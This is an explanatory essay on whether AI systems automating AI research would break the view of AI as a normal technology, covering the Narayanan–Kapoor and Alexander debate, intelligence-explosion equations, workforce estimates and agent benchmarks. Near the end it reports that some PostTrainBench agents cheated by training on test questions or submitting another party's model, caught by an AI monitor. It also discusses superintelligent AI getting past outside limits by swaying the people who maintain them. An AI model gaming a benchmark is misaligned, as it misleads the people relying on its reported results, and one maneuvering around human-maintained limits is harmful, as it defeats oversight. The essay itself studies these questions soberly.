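# AI that automates AI research, and the claim that AI is a normal technology

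## The normal-technology thesis and the objection from self-improving AI

"AI as normal technology" is the view that artificial intelligence, like electricity or the internet, affects society at the pace at which people and organizations adopt it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set it out in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. Readers have since treated the essay as a rival to *AI 2027*, a scenario that a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project had published two weeks earlier. In that scenario, AI systems take over AI research and within a few years far surpass human beings at nearly everything.

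The main objection to the normal-technology view is that AI could improve itself in a feedback loop. An AI system that can do AI research could help build a better system inside the company that owns it, which could then do the same. No hospital, bank or factory would have to change anything for this to happen, so the slow pace at which the economy adopts new technology would be weak evidence of how fast AI itself can advance.

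### From methods to use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish several things that people usually lump together as AI progress. *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as large language models, that make AI more capable. *Innovation* is the development of products and applications that use those methods. *Adoption* is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider social process by which adoption grows. For a disruptive technology, diffusion can require new ways of organizing firms, and new norms and laws. In an interview with the publisher Tim O'Reilly (2025), Narayanan called these changes *adaptation* and said they were the most time-consuming step.

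Each stage also needs its own kind of evidence. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference list benchmarks for methods, "uplift studies" (trials of how much a tool helps working professionals) for products, surveys for early use, and economic indicators for adaptation. A record benchmark score is therefore evidence only about methods.

Electrification is Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of why the last stage determines the overall speed. Factory owners who first installed electric power gained little from it until they redesigned the whole factory around the production line, which meant different buildings, more autonomy for workers, and new ways of hiring and training them. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, productivity statistics showed almost none of these gains. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar gap between access and use in AI. In August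 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

Slow adoption also slows the improvement of the products themselves. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let developers collect better data, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far they could scale up each round. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra described two sources of delay in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a debate with Narayanan. Developers have to wait for real-world data, and people may not want to be test subjects while the system's bugs are being fixed.

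### The objection in four premises

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist who helped write AI 2027, gave the fullest reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and to come out of it so capable that present-day judgments about what AI cannot do will no longer matter. His argument comes to this:

1. AI systems can do AI research, or soon will.
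2. They do it inside the laboratory that built them.
3. AI can therefore become far more capable without diffusing through the economy.
4. A sufficiently capable AI could overwhelm the limits on diffusion.

The laboratory is a *frontier laboratory*, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that develops the most capable AI models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. *AI R&D automation* is the use of AI to do any part of that work, from a chatbot that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do everything.

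The far end of that range is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. The idea goes back to *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* (1966), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but that its systems did not yet design their own successors autonomously. So the first premise is already partly true, and the dispute is over how much further the automation will go.

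*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines *internal deployment* as making a system available exclusively within the organization that developed it. The system does real work there, possibly with permissions that no customer's chatbot has, such as running code on the company's servers. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. *Research compute* is the computing power that a laboratory uses for experiments and for running AI systems that do research, as opposed to serving customers. Chan and colleagues want companies to track how they divide their computing power among such uses, as one indicator of how far automation has gone.

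Alexander argues that AI laboratories avoid the usual obstacles to adopting new technology because they face little regulation, their staff are very good at using AI, and nothing in particular stops them from using the latest model at once. He adds that some of them openly intend to use AI to speed up AI research. This is a fair point against the electrification analogy. A frontier laboratory resembles a maker of electric motors that uses its own motors to make better ones, and it doesn't have to persuade a cautious factory owner to adopt them.

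Alexander also answers the example of self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so he attributes the two decades that self-driving cars needed to the amount of data current AI requires, rather than to a law about how long driving takes to learn. He sees no reason why AI should remain less data-efficient than people, or why it should stop improving once it catches up. This argument addresses one of the two delays Cotra described, the wait for data. It is a weaker answer to the other, because people can still refuse to be test subjects for a system that learns quickly.

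Alexander gives much less support for the fourth premise. He writes that once laboratories have superintelligence, they can use it to overcome other bottlenecks, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. But in his scenario, the most important adopters besides the laboratories are the government and the military, so AI could have large effects before the whole economy adopted it. He thinks these adopters are already moving quickly, and he acknowledges that industrial uses face higher barriers because they require building robots and refitting factories.

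### Two claims, and who denies which

The argument conflates two claims, one of which can be true without the other. The capability claim is that AI can improve quickly inside a laboratory while the rest of the economy changes little. The effects claim is that AI's consequences for the outside world can also arrive sooner than ordinary diffusion would bring them. Premises 1 to 3 are enough for the capability claim. The effects claim also requires premise 4, which does not follow from the first three.

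Alexander asserts both claims. Narayanan and Kapoor deny the effects claim, and their thesis depends on that denial. They write that their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because they think AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when it is deployed.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt the capability claim, though less firmly. They observe that AI researchers have a history of herding around popular ideas and neglecting unfashionable ones, including neural networks, which they neglected for decades. More papers may not help. An analysis of over a billion citations found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more. Hardware and cost impose further limits. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that recursive self-improvement in methods may be possible, and may even bring unbounded speedups, but they think a gradual increase in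 automation is more likely than a single moment when self-improvement begins.

Alexander replies that he does not predict a single moment either. The curves in his group's model are continuous but become very steep. He is right that gradualness does not settle the dispute, because a process can be gradual from week to week and still move too fast for institutions to keep up. The strength of the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would settle it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a back-of-the-envelope calculation that this feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

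The two camps have mostly argued past each other because each has concentrated on a different claim. Alexander calls recursive self-improvement the key point of disagreement and complains that the normal-technology essay gives it little attention. The essay does give it little attention, but an argument about AI's effects can leave the speed of research open. The same division appears in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint statement by members of both camps. The AI 2027 team expects progress to accelerate rapidly around the time that AI automates AI research and the world to be radically transformed within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual, year-on-year economic growth.

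Many people accept the capability claim, at least in part, without accepting the effects claim. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates improvements in models from their wider social and economic consequences. It predicts that AI will shorten the time needed for each gain in capability, while courts, regulators, old computer systems and people's habits continue to slow deployment. Anthropic has a commercial interest in emphasizing the consequences, but it similarly holds that achieving full recursive self-improvement would not by itself imply an immediate change in industrial production or in how societies organize.

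In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), the policy writer Dean Ball imagines a bystander who watches one sports car pass at 200 miles per hour and another at 300. The difference is enormous to anyone in the car, but the bystander may hardly notice it. This is his pessimistic scenario for automated research, in which capabilities accelerate dramatically but most of the public sees more of the same. In his other scenario, the car begins to fly. Ball does not claim to know which is coming, but his comparison shows why an uneventful year in the wider economy would be weak evidence against the capability claim.

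### The first reply: self-improvement is no exception

Narayanan and Kapoor answered Alexander in September 2025 with *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which restates the thesis as a claim about cause and effect. A long chain of events connects a gain in capability to its impact on society, and benefits and risks materialize when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Individuals, firms and governments can intervene at many points along this chain. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this remains true under self-improvement, because many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, and it cannot remove them by improving its own technical design. Narayanan had similarly told O'Reilly that recursive self-improvement, if it came, would not be "an exception to these patterns".

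One difficulty with this reply is that a model running experiments for its own developer is in use, and so counts as deployed under the definition above. If risks arise at deployment, some of them arise at this stage, before any customer or outside institution can respond. The thesis still holds in the sense that somebody has to use the AI before it does anything. But much of the reassurance came from the many steps and people between building an AI and its effects, and there are few such steps inside a laboratory.

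A second difficulty is that Alexander thinks AI would get past outside limits by acting on the people who maintain them, with better arguments, plans and political advice, rather than by redesigning itself. To rule that out, Narayanan and Kapoor need a further claim about how much extra capability can accomplish. In their original essay, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They argue that in many such areas people already perform close to the limit that chance imposes. Alexander answers that he sees no reason to expect the limit to sit at the human level, given how often one exceptional person has surpassed the last. The effects claim depends largely on this disagreement about persuasion and planning, although neither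 side presents it as the center of the dispute over self-improvement.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that self-improvement is not a crux for them and that the AI community is nowhere close to it. Yet in a footnote to the guide, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. That is sensible, but it means the capability claim matters to them after all. If outside limits constrained AI equally firmly at every level of capability, achieving self-improvement would give them no reason to be less confident in their thesis.

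### The position of November 2026

By late 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were treating the question as one for experiment. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a nonprofit research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), and stated its worldview in four theses. The first is that advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology. The second is that the speed at which people and organizations change will limit the pace of social transformation more than the speed at which AI capabilities improve. The third is that existing institutions are a source of stability but also need serious reform. The fourth is that society should rely on a broad set of defenses against AI's risks, centered on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm.

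They place these views on a chart with one axis for how seriously people take AI's transformative potential and another for how seriously they take the bottlenecks downstream of it. They use the term "technological determinists" for people who take only the potential seriously and believe that superintelligence will obliterate the bottlenecks. They reject this belief, which is premise 4 almost word for word, as firmly as they did in 2025. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit them. STABL's founders want to take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

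Their treatment of the capability claim has changed more. In the 2025 guide, they explained why they said little about recursive self-improvement. In 2026, how to measure progress toward it is the first item on STABL's research agenda. Kapoor and colleagues say they take it seriously because their model of AI progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of explosive growth, and they want early warning if they are mistaken. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes their first test, which gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected what the agents produced.

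They draw only a tentative conclusion from two cases, and consider what would follow if later agents did better. If the remaining obstacles to fully automated research prove easy to remove, they write, we should expect "dramatic returns to AI progress". If many stubborn obstacles remain, even a hundredfold speedup of the parts that AI can do would raise the overall pace only a little. Either result would bear directly on the capability claim. Testing the effects claim would require studying what happens when a capable system leaves the laboratory and enters the organizations that are supposed to slow it down.

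## How AI research can feed on itself

The capability claim depends on a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask how fast this loop could run once AI systems do all of the research. The 22 authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. They are concerned with a *software intelligence explosion*, a large acceleration of AI progress from better software alone, with computing hardware roughly fixed. They conclude that the evidence is preliminary and mixed but consistent with such an explosion.

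Engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips, and this feedback has not led to an explosion. Chan and colleagues think AI could differ by taking over more of the work. A faster chip speeds up the design tools but not the engineers, whereas AI systems could replace the researchers. If people still did part of the work, they would slow down the rest, so the simplest version of the argument assumes full automation.

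Better software can add research labour in two ways. If a new algorithm halves the computing power a model needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies. If a new training method makes the model more capable, each copy does better research. The first effect alone could be large. The price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, and much of that fall came from software. Chan and colleagues calculate that at such rates an automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

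Software can go around this loop faster than hardware because it doesn't need a factory. A laboratory that finds a cheaper way to run its model can use it almost immediately on chips it already owns. A better chip design usually takes years to put to use, because manufacturers have to make the chips and builders have to finish the data centers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the time for one trip around the loop the *generation time*. His examples range from decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, to months for a better way of doing a model's main training run, to seconds for changes to the *scaffold*, the ordinary software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools. But the fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. Ord thinks an agent that kept redesigning its own scaffold would probably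 soon run out of improvements, so the overall comparison is closer to months for software and years for hardware.

### The size of the automated workforce

*Effective research labour* is the combined research work of humans and AI systems, counted in equivalent human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate how much of it one company could run by dividing two numbers. The first is the number of *tokens*, the words or parts of words that a language model produces, that OpenAI has the computing power to generate in a day: about 10^13, or ten trillion. The second is the number of tokens in a researcher's working day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10^5 tokens, or half a million, in runs of up to eight hours. The division gives

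10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7,

or 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction in the second number, so their range runs from 2 million to 200 million. Frontier laboratories employ only thousands of researchers today.

The calculation assumes that a run of up to eight hours equals a day of expert work, though a model can run for eight hours without finishing what an expert would. It also assumes that OpenAI uses all its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for customers, and that a model as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models do.

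Chan and colleagues took the method from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. It estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, counting only work on tasks that AI could already do. The interval is wide largely because it is hard to convert tokens into human work. If a person's thinking, at about 380 words a minute, is worth the same per token as a model's output, OpenAI could run about 80 million workers. Basing the conversion instead on the tokens that GPT-5 used on software tasks of known length gives between 2.4 million and 24 million. An older approach, which divides OpenAI's computing power by a rough figure for the human brain's, gives only about 100,000.

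Even 100,000 would be about ten times the total staff of the frontier laboratories, which Epoch AI puts at around 10,000, so the argument can hold even if the token counts are far off. The assumption about how much computation the systems need is a more serious weakness. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who later joined Chan's group, pointed this out in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the fullest earlier statement of the case. The first systems to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of computation to do what an expert does in one second of thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect the computation needed to fall soon afterwards, but then the huge workforce would be a result of the feedback loop, not its starting point.

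### When the loop accelerates

A sudden increase in research labour would speed up progress once. Eth and Davidson guess that the time needed to double the efficiency of AI software might fall from about six months to one or two months. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. Progress would keep getting faster only if better software supplied enough additional automated researchers to more than make up for that extra work.

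Eth and Davidson imagine an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two such researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. The three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. Eth and Davidson call this a "fizzle". Suppose instead that each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The two researchers then write the three papers needed for the second doubling in 1.5 months, and each later doubling is quicker still. Progress accelerates whenever each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

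Chan and colleagues express the same contest with an equation that economists use to study innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, t is time, and dA/dt is the speed at which quality improves. E is effective research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps, since doubling E multiplies dA/dt by 2^λ. If researchers duplicate work or get in each other's way, λ is below 1. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If labour stays the same, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate of A by 2^β.

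Under full automation, AI systems supply all the labour. Chan and colleagues assume that E = kA, where k is a constant, so software that is twice as good supplies twice as much labour. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

(1/A) × dA/dt = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent on the right is positive, and the growth rate rises as the software improves. Researchers usually state this requirement for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the *returns to research effort*. In a period of steady growth, r is also the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research labour, so researchers can try to estimate it from history.

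When r is exactly 1, software improves exponentially, with every doubling taking the same time. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. That would rule out an explosion, but progress can still be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson give an example where r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about thirty times better in a little under a year. If r is 3 instead, the four doublings after the first month take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

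### From today's pace to ten times as fast

To see how quickly progress could accelerate, Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which are averages of estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's Epoch AI article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). With these values, r is about 1.39. Because λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.

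For the first doubling, Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months, an estimate of how long better software currently takes to halve the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes log2(10) ÷ 0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine, the total time is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

| Doublings completed | Length of the latest doubling (months) | Total time (months) | Growth rate compared with the start |
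|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.2 times |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.9 times |
| 7 | 0.9 | 16.0 | 6.6 times |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11.4 times |

When progress is ten times as fast as at the start, work that would have taken a year takes about five weeks. Most of the acceleration comes late. After ten months, software is improving only a little more than twice as fast as at the start.

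The equation cannot hold for much longer than that. If the doublings kept shortening forever, infinitely many of them would fit into about 19 months, and software quality would become infinite. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, and that nobody knows how far away those limits are. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect them just above the level of the first fully automated researchers, because humans are unlikely to be the most intelligent things possible.

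The value of λ is a less obvious weakness. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, as if each new researcher made the others more productive. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too thin to estimate λ and β separately, and they hope the ratio r is more reliable. But the 17-month figure depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. If r stays at 1.39 and λ is 1, the same calculation gives about 23 months. Progress still accelerates, but the timetable is much less certain than the condition for acceleration. The example also has an error in the other direction, because it starts at today's pace and leaves out the one-time speedup from a suddenly larger workforce.

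### How well anyone knows r

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three subfields of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and language models. The central estimates lie between about 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, starts only just above the threshold. The intervals for the other two subfields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend well below it, so a fizzle is quite plausible in both.

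Eth and Davidson had collected figures from a wider set of fields. Epoch AI's central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimization) and 3.5 for programs that solve a certain kind of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson raised these figures to allow for gains in capability that measures of efficiency miss, and reached a best guess of about 1 to 4. But the historical gains came while researchers had ever more computing power for experiments, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth, so they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, which includes the threshold.

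All these estimates compare the growth of software quality with the growth of research labour, and both are hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill estimated labour from the number of papers published in each subfield. (Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of authors, which has much the same faults.) But ideas cross between subfields. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision research that a count of language papers would miss. Counting every computer vision paper would also be wrong, since most have nothing to do with language models. The true r is higher than the estimate if the uncounted labour grew more slowly than the counted labour, and lower if it grew faster.

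The evidence on software quality is even thinner. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate, not yearly figures, so they had to assume steady progress. They note that the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have broken that pattern.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that avoids counting papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model software roughly tripled each year. They give computing power two-thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending. With those weights, OpenAI's research inputs grew slightly faster than its software improved, which makes r about 0.96. The inputs to this figure are rough, and it leaves out research done outside OpenAI, so it does not show that r is below 1. But it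 comes from a frontier laboratory, where an explosion would have to start, and it is lower than all three central estimates that Chan and colleagues used. If computing power for experiments stopped growing, Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction would cut all their estimates by two-thirds, to below 1.

The data are so weak that r could easily be on either side of the threshold. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, similarly warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

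### Better researchers or more of them

Even a precise estimate of r would leave open what "software quality" means. If A measures how efficiently a laboratory can run a model, then E = kA follows from arithmetic, because halving the compute each copy needs doubles the number of copies. But the estimates of r measure how efficiently a laboratory can *train* a model. More efficient training gives the laboratory a more capable model rather than more copies, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in capability is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the two rise in proportion, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

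This result depends on the assumption that E grows in proportion to A. If E grows in proportion to A^c instead, progress accelerates only if c × r is above 1. With r at 1.39, c has to be above 0.72, which means that each doubling of training efficiency has to increase effective research labour by at least 65%. If each doubling increases it by only 50%, progress doesn't accelerate, even though r is still above 1.

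Capability could also matter more than the equation allows. Chan and colleagues point out that even a vast number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. If so, a model that crossed some threshold of insight would add far more research labour than a proportional rule predicts. Ho and Whitfill similarly note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably change very little. But they add that if the equation counted intelligence as the input, it should also count intelligence as the output. Intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r.

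The comparison with genius is therefore a reason to distrust the figure of 20 million researchers, which is meaningful only if each copy is as good as a human expert. It is also a reason to think that a modest improvement in the best model could matter more than millions of extra copies. Ord observes that such models of the loop describe an "efficiency explosion", not an intelligence explosion. He regards them as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on raising their intelligence. But he doubts that even unlimited efficiency would make current methods succeed at tasks whose results are hard to score.

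Running more copies of an AI researcher may also speed up progress less than the standard equation implies. In that equation, enough researchers can produce any amount of progress in any length of time, which the economist Phil Trammell (2026) finds implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify, make and test improvements, often in sequence. AI researchers would similarly have to wait for experiments to finish, divide the work without repeating it, and learn from each other's results. Copies of one model also tend to share the same biases, so Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

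Trammell adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at the same time. If it improves as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. An r below 1 therefore still rules out an explosion, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one.

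Ord reaches a similar view by considering how long each trip around the loop takes. Infinite progress in a finite time would require that time to shrink toward zero, which he thinks very unlikely. He finds it more plausible that growth would first speed up as AI systems replace people and each trip gets shorter. Once the trips can get no shorter, growth would settle at a fast but constant exponential rate, then level off as the software approaches its limits. This would be much less extreme than the infinite growth in the equations, but the first two stages could still take AI far beyond its present abilities.

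Trammell proposes measuring one of the missing quantities by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The results would show the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools can increase that size.

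## Why machine learning research may be easier to automate than other science

The feedback loop can run only if AI systems can do AI research, and they may learn to do that sooner than most other skilled work. Chan and colleagues give several reasons. AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. A company that automated it would gain a large advantage over its competitors. AI companies also have unmatched data on how their own staff work.

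Machine learning research is digital, so an *AI agent* (a model that can run programs and act on the results over many steps) can carry out a whole experiment by writing and running code. Dean Ball, in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, assumes that much of AI research is essentially software engineering, such as making complicated programs run faster. Agents are already very good at software engineering. *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Import AI by Jack Clark of Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real faults in software. Clark thinks flaws in the test prevent much higher scores.

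Automatic scoring lets an agent that changes a training program quickly check whether the resulting model improved. The laboratory can also use the scores to train the agent itself, which makes many attempts and learns from the ones that succeed. Recent progress in mathematics and coding came largely from this method. A laboratory's records of its own code and experiments could provide further training material, but they are private, so outsiders can't judge how much they help.

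Mathematics has most of these features too. The contrast is mainly with sciences that study physical things, and above all living ones.

### One research cycle in each field

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) includes the log of a complete research cycle in machine learning. An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours and one H100, a processor widely used for AI, to make a small language model better at writing short Python programs. The agent first tested the model, which solved none of 20 problems. The agent then searched the web for training data, wrote a training program and filtered out examples that overlapped with the test.

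The first training run used about 203,000 examples and was only 38% complete when it hit a time limit after nearly six hours. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again. The test program then crashed because a file was missing, so the agent worked out which one and downloaded it. The retrained model solved 28.7% of 150 problems. With 48 minutes left, the agent started one more run, which raised the score to 37.3%. The whole cycle took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent and up to about $30 for the processor.

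Suppose instead that a biologist wants to know whether disabling a gene slows the growth of a tumour. Choosing the gene and designing the edit are computer work, and could go as quickly as the agent's first steps. But the biologist then has to order materials, wait days for them to arrive, and edit living cells. Human cells in a dish divide about once a day at best, so growing a usable population from a single edited cell takes weeks. The biologist can't check whether the edit worked or start measuring growth until then. If the edit failed, the biologist has to go back to the cells, so a mistake that set the agent back six hours could set the biologist back a month.

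A result found in cells in a dish may also fail to hold in an animal. A mouse is pregnant for about three weeks and its young take another six weeks or more to mature, so breeding a new strain for the experiment takes months. A treatment based on the result would still have to go through clinical trials, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that these take years because of regulation and safety risks. AI could help to choose better genes to study and reduce the number of wasted experiments, but the cells would still take time to grow and the mice would still take time to breed.

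The contrast is weaker for the largest AI models, because training one can take three months or more. Researchers therefore experiment on small models, which helps only if the results carry over to large ones.

### How agents do on well-specified tasks

The best-known measure of agents' progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *time horizon* as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. The method, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, is to estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, give the same tasks to an agent, and fit a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

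P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where P is the agent's chance of success, t is the time an expert needs, h is the time horizon, and β (beta) measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. If β is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon. A horizon of ten hours thus describes the difficulty of the tasks. The agent itself may finish them much faster, and it still fails half of them.

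Chan and colleagues write that the best systems could do only seconds-long tasks in 2023 and can now do AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, gives a doubling time of four months for time horizons, or an eightfold increase each year.

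As time horizons have grown, their exact values have become harder to trust, though the direction of progress is much clearer. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR analysed the runs. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added more open-ended tasks to METR's original set, along with tasks that they estimate would take people far longer. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its performance in a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

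A long horizon on METR's tasks doesn't imply an equally long one on a company's own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on tasks inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR-style horizons are estimated from the models' scores on a general index of capabilities, so part of the gap could come from errors in converting scores to horizons. But OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A constant conversion error wouldn't explain that slower growth.

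The Python exercise was one of 28 in PostTrainBench, which measures how well agents can do *post-training*, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Rank and colleagues paired each of four small models with each of seven benchmarks, which covered subjects including mathematics, science questions and health advice. For each pair, an agent had ten hours on one processor and no starter code. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The models scored 7.5% without post-training, and the versions that their developers had post-trained scored 51.1%.

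These averages make the agents' training look more useful than it was. Showing the original models a few solved examples, with no training, raised their score to 18.1%, so the best agent's training beat a good prompt by only about five points. The averages also make the agents look worse against the developers, who had far more computing power and had to produce models that were good at many things. When agents could concentrate on one skill, they sometimes beat the developers. One agent raised a Google model's score on calling software functions to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

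Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a model that someone else had trained. Rank and colleagues used another AI model to detect cheating, and gave those runs the untouched model's score. PostTrainBench therefore shows that agents can run the whole loop and improve a chosen score, but not that they can improve a model in general. Progress has been fast. The best Claude agent scored 9.9% with a model from September 2025 and 17.1% with one from November. By July 2026, OpenAI was advertising that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and The Decoder reported that the prompt for this work was fairly underspecified.

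Anthropic set its agents a problem closer to original research: how to train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one. It is a small-scale version of the problem people would face in supervising AI smarter than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (score of the strong model − score of the weak model) ÷ (score of the strong model if trained on correct answers − score of the weak model)

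A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if the teacher had made no mistakes. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing code and findings, and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

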